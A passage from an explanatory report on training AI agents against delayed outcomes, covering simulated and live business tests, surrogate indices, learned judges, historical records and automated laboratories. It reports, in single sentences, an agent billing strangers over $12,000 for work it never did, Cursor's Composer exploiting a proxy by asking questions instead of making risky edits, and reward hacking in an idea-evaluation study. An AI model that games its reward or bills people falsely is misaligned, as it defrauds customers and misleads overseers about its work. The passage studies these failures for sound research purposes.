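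Training made the model more consistent but not noticeably better at diagnosis. Part of the fall in withdrawals comes from one quarter run by the untrained model, in which the agent misread a single onion order and switched off cover 31 times in two days. If all 31 count as withdrawals, they make up almost half of the untrained model's total, though its other quarters would still average about 3.5 withdrawals each.

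The gain in profit was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about $700 to a gain of $3,700. Detecting a gain of this size with 80% probability would take roughly 55 quarters per version. A simulator can easily generate that many, but they would cover only one business.

Better instructions seem to have helped more than training. On the business used for development, the untrained model's average rose from −$8,599 to +$1,216 when the researchers rewrote its instructions, partly because fewer runs crashed. Training then raised the average to +$2,419. The researchers had learned from earlier runs that the agent should cover every account from the first day, and they put this in the new instructions, so people did much of the learning from delayed consequences.

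To keep its promises to customers in the test business, the trained agent spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190, mostly when it could have bought the goods wholesale on credit. It held less than a day's stock on average, but suppliers took 1.3 days to deliver. All its practice had started on Day 60 or later, so training had never directly rewarded better stocking in the first two months.

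### From simulators to live businesses

All six businesses in SMB Bench share one simulator and one rule for how customers react, so success in the sixth business is evidence only that a habit carries over to new products and suppliers. Real restaurants might forgive a shortfall after an apology or leave for good after the first shortfall, and replay can't show which they would do.

Tests in live businesses involve real customers but can't be rerun from the same starting point. In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a Stockholm café staffed by human baristas. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that by mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. The agent set up electricity, permits and supplier accounts competently. But on some days it ordered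 too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the café to sell sandwiches. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the agent ordering 120 eggs even though the café had no stove.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the agent lost track of earlier purchases once they dropped out of its context. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, described a similar lapse at the company's San Francisco shop, where the AI manager had to be reminded of a policy it had written.

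According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, the café's Gemini agent lost $6,000 before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model. If the café does better under GPT, the reason could be the new model, the end of set-up costs, or that more people have heard of the place.

Shorter live tests have more businesses but hardly any time for consequences to appear. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes a test in which three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra spent little on advertising and came first, with no sales and an average loss of $89. *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs' page for the test, lists a business that printed funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. After three days, nobody can tell whether that money was wasted or would have brought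 in customers later, so the ranking favours agents that do very little. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a 72-hour test in which each agent had $300. None earned anything, and one billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done.

ZenML describes a compromise in which Andon Labs copies the state of a real business into a simulation called a digital clone. A clone of the café could start with Tuesday's actual stock and cash and compare two bread orders on the same simulated Wednesday. The comparison would be exact inside the clone, but the customers would still be simulated. Before training on such comparisons, a developer could run a few randomised tests in the real business to check whether the clone predicts their results.

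## Choosing a signal that arrives sooner

A digital clone predicts a late result by simulating the events that lead to it. A company can also train its agent on a *proxy signal*, an earlier measurement that replaces the late outcome. If the software company could score each sale after three weeks instead of six months, it could complete about 17 successive rounds a year instead of two. Faster rounds would help only if the actions that raise the score also win sales.

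The score could come from the customer's early behaviour, from a model that judges the agent's work, or from records of sales that ended long ago.

### Predicting a sale from its first weeks

Cancer trials often measure tumour size because survival takes too long to observe. One early measurement can miss much of what a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a prediction of the late outcome. If $Y$ is the late outcome, $s$ the early measurements and $x$ what the company knew about the customer beforehand, the *surrogate index* is

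$$\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s,\ X=x]$$

The company could use it to test a new version of its sales agent as follows.

1. It takes last year's finished sales and fits a model that predicts signatures from the first three weeks (replies, demonstrations, use of a free trial) and from the customer's size and industry.
2. It assigns new customers at random to the old or the new version, and calculates each customer's index after three weeks.
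3. It subtracts the old version's average index from the new version's, which gives an estimate of the effect on signatures.

The estimate relies on unconfoundedness, which random assignment provides, and on two other assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that the agent's version affects signing only through the early measurements, and that once the company has those measurements, knowing the version doesn't help predict who will sign. *Comparability* means that customers with the same early measurements and background are equally likely to sign in last year's data and in the new test. The company can't check surrogacy with these data, because the new test has no signatures yet and last year's sales don't involve the new version.

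Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. A randomised trial had put 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group, and researchers had nine years of employment records for them. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set the long-term Riverside results aside, fitted the index on 13,725 people from three other places, and tried to estimate the 6.4-point effect from early data.

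| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

The programme urged people to take any job, and its effect was large at first and then faded. Anyone who assumed that the effect after six quarters would last would have overestimated the long-term effect by almost a factor of two. The index came close to the long-term effect seven and a half years before the trial ended, because the data from the other places reflected how long early jobs tend to last.

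After one quarter, though, the index was badly wrong. Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could test surrogacy directly. One quarter of measurements left an effect of 5.2 points unexplained, while six quarters left only 0.4. Somebody running the trial for the first time wouldn't have known whether one, three or six quarters were enough. Nor could they have relied on the data alone, since without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of measurements were consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

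### When raising the proxy loses sales

Suppose the company uses demonstrations as its only early measurement. Under the old policy, 10% of customers are keen and book a demonstration, and 20% of them sign. The other 90% don't book, and 2% of them sign. The overall signing rate is $0.10 \times 20\% + 0.90 \times 2\% = 3.8\%$.

A new policy presses every customer to book. The keen customers behave as before. Another 20% of customers book just to end the conversation. The pressure annoys everyone who wasn't keen, so only 1% of them sign, whether or not they book.

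| Policy | Customers who book | Signing rate the index predicts | Actual signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| New | 30% | 7.4% | 2.9% |

The index predicts that sales will nearly double, but they fall by about a quarter. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Keenness causes both the bookings and the signatures, so extra bookings from customers who aren't keen don't lead to more sales. If that were the only problem, sales would stay at 3.8%. They fall because the pressure also puts customers off in a way that the booking figures don't capture.

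The 2024 paper *Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* also distinguishes hidden causes that early and late outcomes share from effects that bypass the early measurements. Recording more measurements, such as how long customers stay in the demonstration, makes it less likely that an effect will bypass them all, but it doesn't necessarily remove a hidden cause like keenness.

The company wouldn't find the problem by checking whether bookings still predict signatures, because they do. Under the new policy, 7.3% of customers who book go on to sign, compared with 1% of those who don't book, even though the policy increased bookings and lost sales.

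### How often early results mislead

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared early and late results for 1,098 variants from 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They used the first 14 days of data to predict the effect over 63 days. The two gave the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But 79% of the 63-day results weren't significant, so a rule that always answered "no significant effect" would have been right 79% of the time. (The 95% also can't be exact. The index found no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, so the two methods must have disagreed in at least 7.5%.)

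Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit after 63 days, and none were significantly harmful. Netflix would have launched 65% of all the changes that had a significant benefit after 63 days. Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter tests are worth the errors. A company that misses 35% of its good changes needs about 1.5 times as many tests to find the same number, and cutting the cycle from two months to two weeks allows up to four times as many. This assumes that the company has enough further ideas of the same quality and that extra tests cost little.

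Netflix had an easier problem than the sales company because the first 14 days count towards the 63-day average that its index predicts. The sales company can't observe part of a signature in the first weeks of a sale. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. It lists rare, one-off events such as travel bookings among the cases where the short-term version of an outcome can be a poor guide.

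The experts agreed that an effect rarely changes from positive to negative over time, or the reverse. The exceptions mostly involve content quality, prices, and games that push players to spend. When Facebook weakened its ranking rules against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, those users were more active on most measures after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. When Bing deliberately made its results worse, people searched more to complete the same task but gradually came back less often.

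A sales agent can offer discounts, exaggerate and pester customers, so these exceptions may apply to it more often than to a typical website test. There is also little evidence about harmful changes, because platforms usually stop a test that is going badly before its long-term effects appear.

How a company combines early measurements matters too. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested a surrogate index, which combines early measurements to predict a long-term outcome. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on 18-month revenue. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months didn't detectably beat the status quo.

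An early measurement is safest when the change is modest and the company has already measured the long-term effects of similar changes in randomised tests. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index learned from notification tests could be very misleading when used to judge changes to ranking. A proxy can also work for some customers but not others, and *PROXIMA* (2026) offers a method for scoring a proxy's reliability and finding the groups for which it fails.

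### Judging the work instead of waiting

Automated tests are the usual way to get quick feedback on software. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often changes that pass these tests would satisfy the people who maintain the code. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

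Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. METR divided each model's merge rate by this figure, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

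Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the issue. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer would, and METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the problems. Newer models may also do better. These limits make the study weak evidence about what agents can achieve. It is still strong evidence that passing tests is an incomplete reward, because training on these tests would have given full credit to many changes that a maintainer would reject.

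Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write a test to check one particular fix, so it may fail a different solution that works. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked.

A developer can instead train a judge on what happened to real work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, using 38,241 conversations between users and coding agents on the OpenHands platform. They divided the conversations into 151,837 *segments*, each running from a user's request until the agent declared the work finished. They knew whether the related pull request had merged for only 6% of segments. For 4%, they knew the *code survival*, the share of the segment's lines that remained in the final merged change.

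To learn from the other segments, Wang and colleagues wrote 24 *rubrics*, which are questions such as whether the agent misunderstood the request, skipped testing or frustrated the user. A large language model answered them for every segment without seeing the outcome. The team then trained a smaller model, the critic, to predict the rubric answers and, where it was known, the outcome. The critic takes about a second per segment, while the outcome could take days to arrive.

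They measured accuracy as the chance that a critic ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. For code survival, a critic trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.45, and the best critic trained on real outcomes scored 0.69. Real outcomes clearly helped, but the best critic still got about three comparisons in ten wrong. The score also depended heavily on the definition of success. It was 0.69 when a segment counted as a success only if all its code survived, but fell to 0.54 when half was enough.

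The critic was more useful for choosing among finished attempts. Wang and colleagues tested this on the 148 benchmark tasks where some of eight attempts passed the tests and others failed. The critic's choice passed 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice and 45.6% for the critic trained only on benchmarks. All eight attempts had the same result on the other 352 tasks, so the gain over random choice across all 500 tasks is about 4.7 percentage points.

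They also used the critic to pick examples for training a coding model.

| Training examples | Tasks solved out of 500 |
|---|---|
| None | 233 |
| Random segments | 231 |
| Segments the critic rated highest | 239 |
| Segments whose code all survived | 252 |

Six extra tasks could easily be luck. Segments with known good outcomes worked better than segments the critic predicted would do well, so a company should use real outcomes wherever it has them. Wang and colleagues scored all of these results with the benchmark's unit tests. They didn't test whether a model trained with the critic writes code that lasts longer in real projects.

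A learned judge is most reliable when the work it scores resembles the work it was trained on. One judge, trained on outcomes without rubrics, helped choose among attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did worse than chance on attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. Adding rubrics to its training fixed this. A company that replaces the model behind its agent should therefore test the judge again before training on the judge's scores.

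### Learning from outcomes already on record

A company that has sold software for ten years already has thousands of finished sales and can train an AI system on them without waiting.

Meta did this with advertisements. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used past cases in which an advertiser had tried several texts while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. This removed many possible confounders. From pairs of such texts, they trained a reward model to predict which would get more clicks per view. They then trained a language model to write text $y$ for an advertisement $x$ that maximised, on average,

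$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\text{KL} - \alpha\,\text{length}(y)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and KL measures how much the new model's word probabilities differ from the original model's. Without the length penalty, the model wrote texts that were too long.

In a ten-week test in 2024, 34,849 American advertisers were randomly assigned to get suggestions from either this model or one that imitated selected examples. This model raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7% to 13%). Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare and noisy to train on. The test is good evidence that training on past click records can increase clicks, but it doesn't show whether the advertisers sold more.

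Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The model saw each question with news headlines from before a randomly chosen date, and gave a probability $\hat p$. If $y$ is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it didn't, the reward was

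$$R = -(\hat p - y)^2$$

This rewards honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% earns the most on average.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, weakened this incentive because it shrinks the rare, large penalties for confident mistakes. The division raised the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% from 7.9% to 39.3%. After training on a further 100,000 generated questions with another algorithm, the model had an average squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.25.

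### When the answer leaks into the data

Training on old outcomes works only if the model can't already see the answers, which can leak in several ways. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that a model may have read about resolved events during pre-training. It recommends testing on questions that were still open while the model was training. Turtel and colleagues trained on the questions only once, in date order, because on a second pass the model had in effect already learned how later events turned out. They also used another model to remove test questions whose headlines revealed the answer.

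The choice of questions can also leak the answers. Suppose a developer collects resolved questions in June, including "Will this firm go bankrupt by December?" That question can have resolved by June only if the answer was yes. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem in their test by including only questions whose original closing date had passed.

Sales records can also reveal the outcome to the judge. If staff assign an onboarding manager only after a customer signs, a judge trained with that field will look almost perfect on old sales but be useless on new ones, where the field is still empty. The company should reconstruct what the agent could have known on the day it acted, and test the judge on sales that came after the ones used to train it.

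Old results can mislead a model in training even without leakage. Xu et al. note that rewarding a model for one realised outcome can teach it to rationalise whatever happened. When an unlikely event occurs, a reckless forecast that predicted it seems well reasoned.

### Actions that nobody tried

Records are unusually useful for forecasting because a forecast doesn't affect the event it predicts. Once the company knows whether the event happened, it can calculate the reward for every possible forecast. By contrast, a record of a sale shows only the result of the emails the company actually sent.

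The difference matters most when a model invents new actions, as in research. Citations take a long time to show how good a research idea was. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used them to build 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, then trained a model to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The 30-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking's 81.6%. On papers from 2025, after the training period, it reached 83.1%. It also did better than the same model before this training when both papers came from the same author, so it is unlikely to have relied only on famous names or institutions.

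Tong and colleagues then used a smaller trained judge to reward a second model for proposing ideas. Three other language models rated its ideas above those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when an untrained judge provided the rewards, so the citation record can account for only part of the gain. Nobody carried out the ideas, and the judge's training data covered only published papers, which leaves out ideas that people abandoned.

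Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, tried to make the evaluation less circular by comparing each new idea with a historical one for the same research goal and weighting the result by the historical idea's citations. Their trained model again did better, but the impact of the new ideas is still an estimate. Training can go wrong even when a model only has to choose between two existing ideas. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reinforcement learning alone led to consistent reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) and incomplete reasoning, so the researchers first trained the model on examples of good reasoning.

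Jiang and colleagues describe their advertising work as a single round of learning from fixed data. They suggest feeding the results of new advertisements back into training so that the model can explore formats missing from the records. Until a company does that, it is safest to use records to choose among actions that people have often tried in similar circumstances.

### Training at two speeds

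A company can train often on a proxy that arrives sooner than the true outcomes, and check the proxy against those outcomes as they come in. This keeps most of the proxy's speed and limits the damage when it fails.

1. It keeps a holdout on a frozen version of the agent. For every customer, it records which version acted, what the agent saw and how the proxy scored the result.
2. It trains on the proxy every week, with a limit on how far the policy may move from the last version that true outcomes have confirmed.
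3. It gives a small random share of customers an unusual but acceptable offer, so that the records cover more than the agent's habits.
4. Whenever a group of sales reaches six months, it refits the proxy on them and compares the predicted gain over the frozen version with the real one.
5. If the gap is larger than chance can explain, it stops training on the proxy, goes back to the last confirmed version and looks for the cause.

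In the example with demonstrations, the proxy predicted a gain of 3.6 percentage points, but sales fell by 0.9 points, a gap of 4.5 points. The company would need about 250 customers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and about 6,300 per group to detect the 0.9-point fall. It therefore needs far fewer customers to find out that its proxy is wrong than to measure the harm. At 100 leads a day, it could enrol both groups of 250 in five days, before the six-month wait.

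The company should also test each refitted proxy on results that it didn't use for fitting. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that before Netflix adopted a new proxy metric, researchers used 123 past tests to estimate how much long-term benefit would have come from using the old and new metrics to decide what to launch. In this kind of comparison, a worthless proxy can look good across many small tests, because a group that happens to contain keener customers will have both more early activity and more sales. To avoid this, Sigerson and colleagues suggest splitting the customers in each test at random, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

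A proxy that passes these checks can still get worse as training continues. Suppose a judge's score is an attempt's true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest-scoring of eight attempts raises the average score by 2.0 and the true quality by 1.0. Picking from a thousand raises them by 4.6 and 2.3. Quality still improves, but the score now overstates the improvement by 2.3 instead of 1.0.

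Training can do worse than this because it changes which attempts the agent makes. The agent runs out of easy improvements, but once it finds a flaw in the proxy, it can exploit that flaw in every sale. Sigerson and colleagues describe a platform where people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the platform responds by sending everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 goes up but no longer predicts activity on day 60 as well. Cursor's Composer exploited a similar flaw when it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

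METR's study weakly suggests the same drift in coding. The models' test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than their scores from maintainers, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

With weekly updates, about 26 new versions go out before the first has six months of results, so the company also needs earlier warnings. It can have people review a random sample of the agent's conversations, or track a measurement not used in training, such as use of the free trial after two months. If the training score rises while these stay flat or fall, the company should pause without waiting for the sales figures. Wang and colleagues recommend watching for shifts in the distribution of a critic's scores, which can reveal that the agent has started producing work unlike anything the critic was trained on.

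## Learning from laboratory experiments

Biology limits how fast cells grow, so a laboratory waiting for them often can't get results sooner, whereas a company waiting for a sale can try to get an earlier decision. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where a program can check a candidate answer at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

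A round of experiments has four stages.

| Stage | What automation can shorten | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Design: choose what to try | Reading, planning, writing instructions | – |
| Build: make the samples | Queues, weighing, pipetting | Growing cells for the samples |
| Test: run and measure them | Queues, moving samples, taking readings | The reaction, the growth of a culture, the follow-up of patients |
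| Analyse: interpret the results | Nearly all of it | – |

If a fraction $f$ of a round's time is fixed, automation can make the whole round at most $1/f$ times faster. A ten-day round with a 20-hour reaction could become up to 12 times faster, but a 30-month clinical trial with 24 months of follow-up could become at most 1.25 times faster.

### Six rounds of protein synthesis

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and *lysate* (the contents of broken-up cells) rather than in living cells. The ingredients interact, so a good recipe is hard to find by reasoning alone. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 searched for a cheaper recipe using an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

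GPT-5 designed one plate at a time, choosing 78 mixtures and assigning each to four wells. Software rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots mixed the ingredients, usually left them to react for 20 hours, and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein was made in each well. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next batch.

| Step | Plates | Different mixtures | Changes that people made |
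|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated some stock solutions to make dispensing more accurate |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | – |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and lysate; gave GPT-5 the internet, data tools and a paper with the best known recipe |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | – |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Began selecting designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning |

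The best previous recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which Olsen and colleagues published in 2025, cost $698 per gram of protein. GPT-5's cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less, and made 27% more protein per litre. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that once the model had the tools and the paper, it took three rounds and two months to set the record.

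Part of the saving came from people's choices. The new recipe costs about $1,283 per litre, compared with $1,676 for the old one. Only about $64 of the difference comes from cheaper reagents. Nearly all the rest comes from using less lysate and DNA, and the laboratory's protocol set those amounts. These smaller amounts alone would have cut the cost per gram by about 20% if the yield had stayed the same. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that made more protein from less lysate. The comparison also uses Olsen's published yield, so differences between the two laboratories may have affected the result.

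The six steps took six months, or about 30 days each. If all the plates in a step had reacted at once, the six reactions would have taken five days in total. Even in the last three steps, which took about 20 days each, the reaction took up only 4% of the time. Reaction time therefore barely limited the project's speed, and better logistics could in principle have made even the later steps many times faster.

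### What the wells and the rounds contributed

Testing all 28,008 mixtures from the six steps one after another, at 20 hours each, would have taken about 64 years, so the search was possible only because many wells ran in parallel. But adding wells has diminishing returns. If the quality of random mixtures followed a normal distribution, the best of the 7,502 mixtures in Step 0 would be about 3.8 standard deviations above the average. The best of 28,008 random mixtures tested at once would be only about 4.1 above it.

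To judge what the successive rounds added, suppose that later designs had been no better than the first ones. Any mixture would then be equally likely to be the best so far, and Step 1 would have beaten Step 0 with a probability of

$$\frac{1{,}656}{7{,}502 + 1{,}656} \approx 18\%$$

Each of the five later steps lowered the best cost. The chance of this happening by luck alone is about 1 in 1,700, so something almost certainly improved between rounds.

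It's much harder to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's learning. People changed the ingredients before Step 2, and they changed the DNA, the lysate and the model's tools before Step 3, where performance jumped. Step 1 is the cleanest comparison, but it is weak evidence on its own because there was an 18% chance of a new record by luck. A laboratory could measure the effect of learning directly by using a second copy of the model as a holdout, which would design a few plates in each round without seeing any earlier results.

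Smith and colleagues report no updates to GPT-5's weights. The model learned only in context, from the result files and its own notebook entries, so another copy starting a new project would need those records to use what it had learned. They consider the amount of data sufficient for reinforcement learning. That depends on whether a developer counts plates or individual results, because GPT-5 designed whole plates. The six steps contain 480 episodes, each with 78 measured results, all for one protein. When the team used one of the best recipes to make twelve other proteins, only six were produced in amounts visible in a standard test.

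The project also tested a faster signal. In the first three steps, another language model, in the role of a senior scientist, scored each design before the robots ran it. Selecting designs by these scores may not have helped. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in Steps 3 and 4, when the team chose designs at random.

### Better guesses and fewer tests

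A more capable model can reduce the number of experiments by proposing better candidates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports laboratory tests of small proteins designed to attach to chosen targets, with evidence of binding for all five targets. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.

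RFdiffusion, a specialised design program from 2023, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. OpenAI points out that the rate depends heavily on how strictly researchers filter candidates and how they define binding, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory needs to test 26 designs at a 10.9% success rate and 15 at 19%. Either batch fits on one plate, so the higher rate saves materials but hardly any time.

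In a second test, GPT-6.2 rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new sequences (about 70%) bound their targets. It also redesigned parts of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of 272 versions (about 66%) still worked. These rates are much higher than in the first test, but the task was easier because the model started from molecules that already bound their targets. The two tests also posed different problems, so the second was not another round of learning on the first problem.

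### Scoring what the laboratory made

Fast experiments help only if the laboratory can detect when one succeeds. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, mixes powders, heats them and identifies the product from how it scatters X-rays. If a recipe fails, software proposes another. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reports that the A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

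In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. In the A-Lab's target structures, each element had a separate position, and the automated analysis often couldn't distinguish the two arrangements.

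Robots still ran a long series of syntheses with little human help, but the dispute is serious for a learning system. If a program rewards every product that resembles its target in the X-ray data, the model can learn to make familiar compounds and be rewarded as if they were new. Having experts check a random sample would slow the round slightly, but it would show how often the automated score is wrong.

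### Experiments as a training signal

Periodic Labs, which Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk founded in 2025, wants to train models on the results of its own experiments. The investor a16z describes the plan as making nature the reinforcement learning environment: the model predicts a material's properties, robots make the material, and the measurement provides the reward. Contrary Research explains that published papers are a poor substitute for these experiments because researchers rarely publish failures. According to the company's launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), one experiment can produce gigabytes of data.

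Periodic released its first model, Neon, in September 2026. According to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Fedus, Neon has about a trillion parameters and learned from the company's laboratory data to interpret X-ray patterns. Neon beat GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark for this task.

Unlike the GPT-5 project, Periodic used laboratory data to update a model's weights. It started with interpreting results, the skill at issue in the A-Lab dispute. Neon reportedly does this well, which shortens the analysis stage, but that isn't evidence that a model trained this way chooses better experiments. Testing that would require a comparison over several rounds of experiments.

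Fedus's experience suggests that analysis is a bottleneck. Soon after Periodic built a small laboratory, its scientists had more data than they could understand. They also needed to record the purpose of each experiment, since old measurements are hard to use without knowing it. The team tried having scientists wear cameras, which the scientists disliked, and then switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

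### Amodei's argument about the speed of the world

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists factors that would limit a very capable AI, including missing data, the complexity of some problems, human institutions and physical laws. Another is the speed of the outside world, because cells and animals develop at their own pace and some experiments can't begin until earlier ones finish.

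Amodei argues that intelligence can find ways around many of these limits over time. A better scientist can choose more informative experiments, invent new instruments, or replace an animal study with a test on cells. He therefore expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, but not into a few days.

The protein project gives this some support. Before GPT-5 saw Olsen's paper, it had suggested several of the ingredients that made Olsen's recipe cheap. In Step 3, with the paper and better tools, it immediately proposed many mixtures that beat the previous best in small wells. Reading about an experiment is much faster than repeating it, but better DNA and lysate were also introduced in Step 3, so they may explain some of the improvement.

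Computation can replace some experiments but not others. On Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven AI models searched for new materials that could carry heat out of computer chips. All seven found candidates that should be stable according to calculations, with GPT-5.6 Sol averaging four per run. But only one candidate, also from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible route for making it. A faster search would therefore mostly add materials that nobody knows how to make.

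Amodei's forecast depends mainly on how many *successive* experiments a discovery needs. A model that cuts a screen from 10,000 wells to 100 saves money, but if all the wells run at once, the screen still takes 20 hours. The waiting falls by two-thirds if a model reaches the same answer in two rounds instead of six. None of these cases measures how much time a stronger model saves by needing fewer rounds, because none compares it with a weaker model on the same multi-round problem.

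### From a screen to a clinical trial

A laboratory working at the recent pace of the GPT-5 project could complete about 180 successive rounds of experiments in ten years. Clinical trials allow far fewer rounds, though the number depends on how well the drug works.

Many trials compare how often something bad, such as a heart attack, happens in two equal groups. If the drug multiplies the risk at any moment by $h$, the number of events needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect is roughly

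$$d \approx \frac{31.4}{(\ln h)^2}$$

A trial needs about 630 events to detect the effect of a drug that cuts the risk by 20%, but only about 65 for a drug that halves it. Suppose a trial has 2,000 patients and untreated patients have events at a rate of 10% a year.

| Effect of the drug | Patients | Time to collect enough events |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts risk by 20% | 2,000 | 4.2 years |
| Cuts risk by 20% | 4,000 | 1.9 years |
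| Halves risk | 2,000 | 5 months |

These times leave out recruitment, safety follow-up and the earlier phases of testing. They support Amodei's point that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only modestly. An AI that designed much better drugs would shorten trials without making any patient's disease progress faster. Including more patients also shortens trials.

The trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine shows how fast a clinical trial can be. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack et al., 2020) reported 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, all within four months of the start of the main trial. The result came quickly because the trial had about 43,000 participants, the disease was spreading fast and the vaccine worked very well. Even so, volunteers received their doses three weeks apart, and the main analysis counted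 cases only from a week after the second dose, a four-week wait that more volunteers could not have shortened.

Amodei thought that about a year per drug, with many drugs in parallel and a few tries at each problem, would be fast enough for the forecast. That is plausible for infections and for cancers that return quickly, but much less so for a drug meant to prevent dementia in healthy 50-year-olds, because hardly any of them would develop it within a year even without treatment. Researchers could use an early sign in the blood as a proxy, but showing that changing it prevents dementia could take decades.

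## Estimating how fast deployment learning could compound

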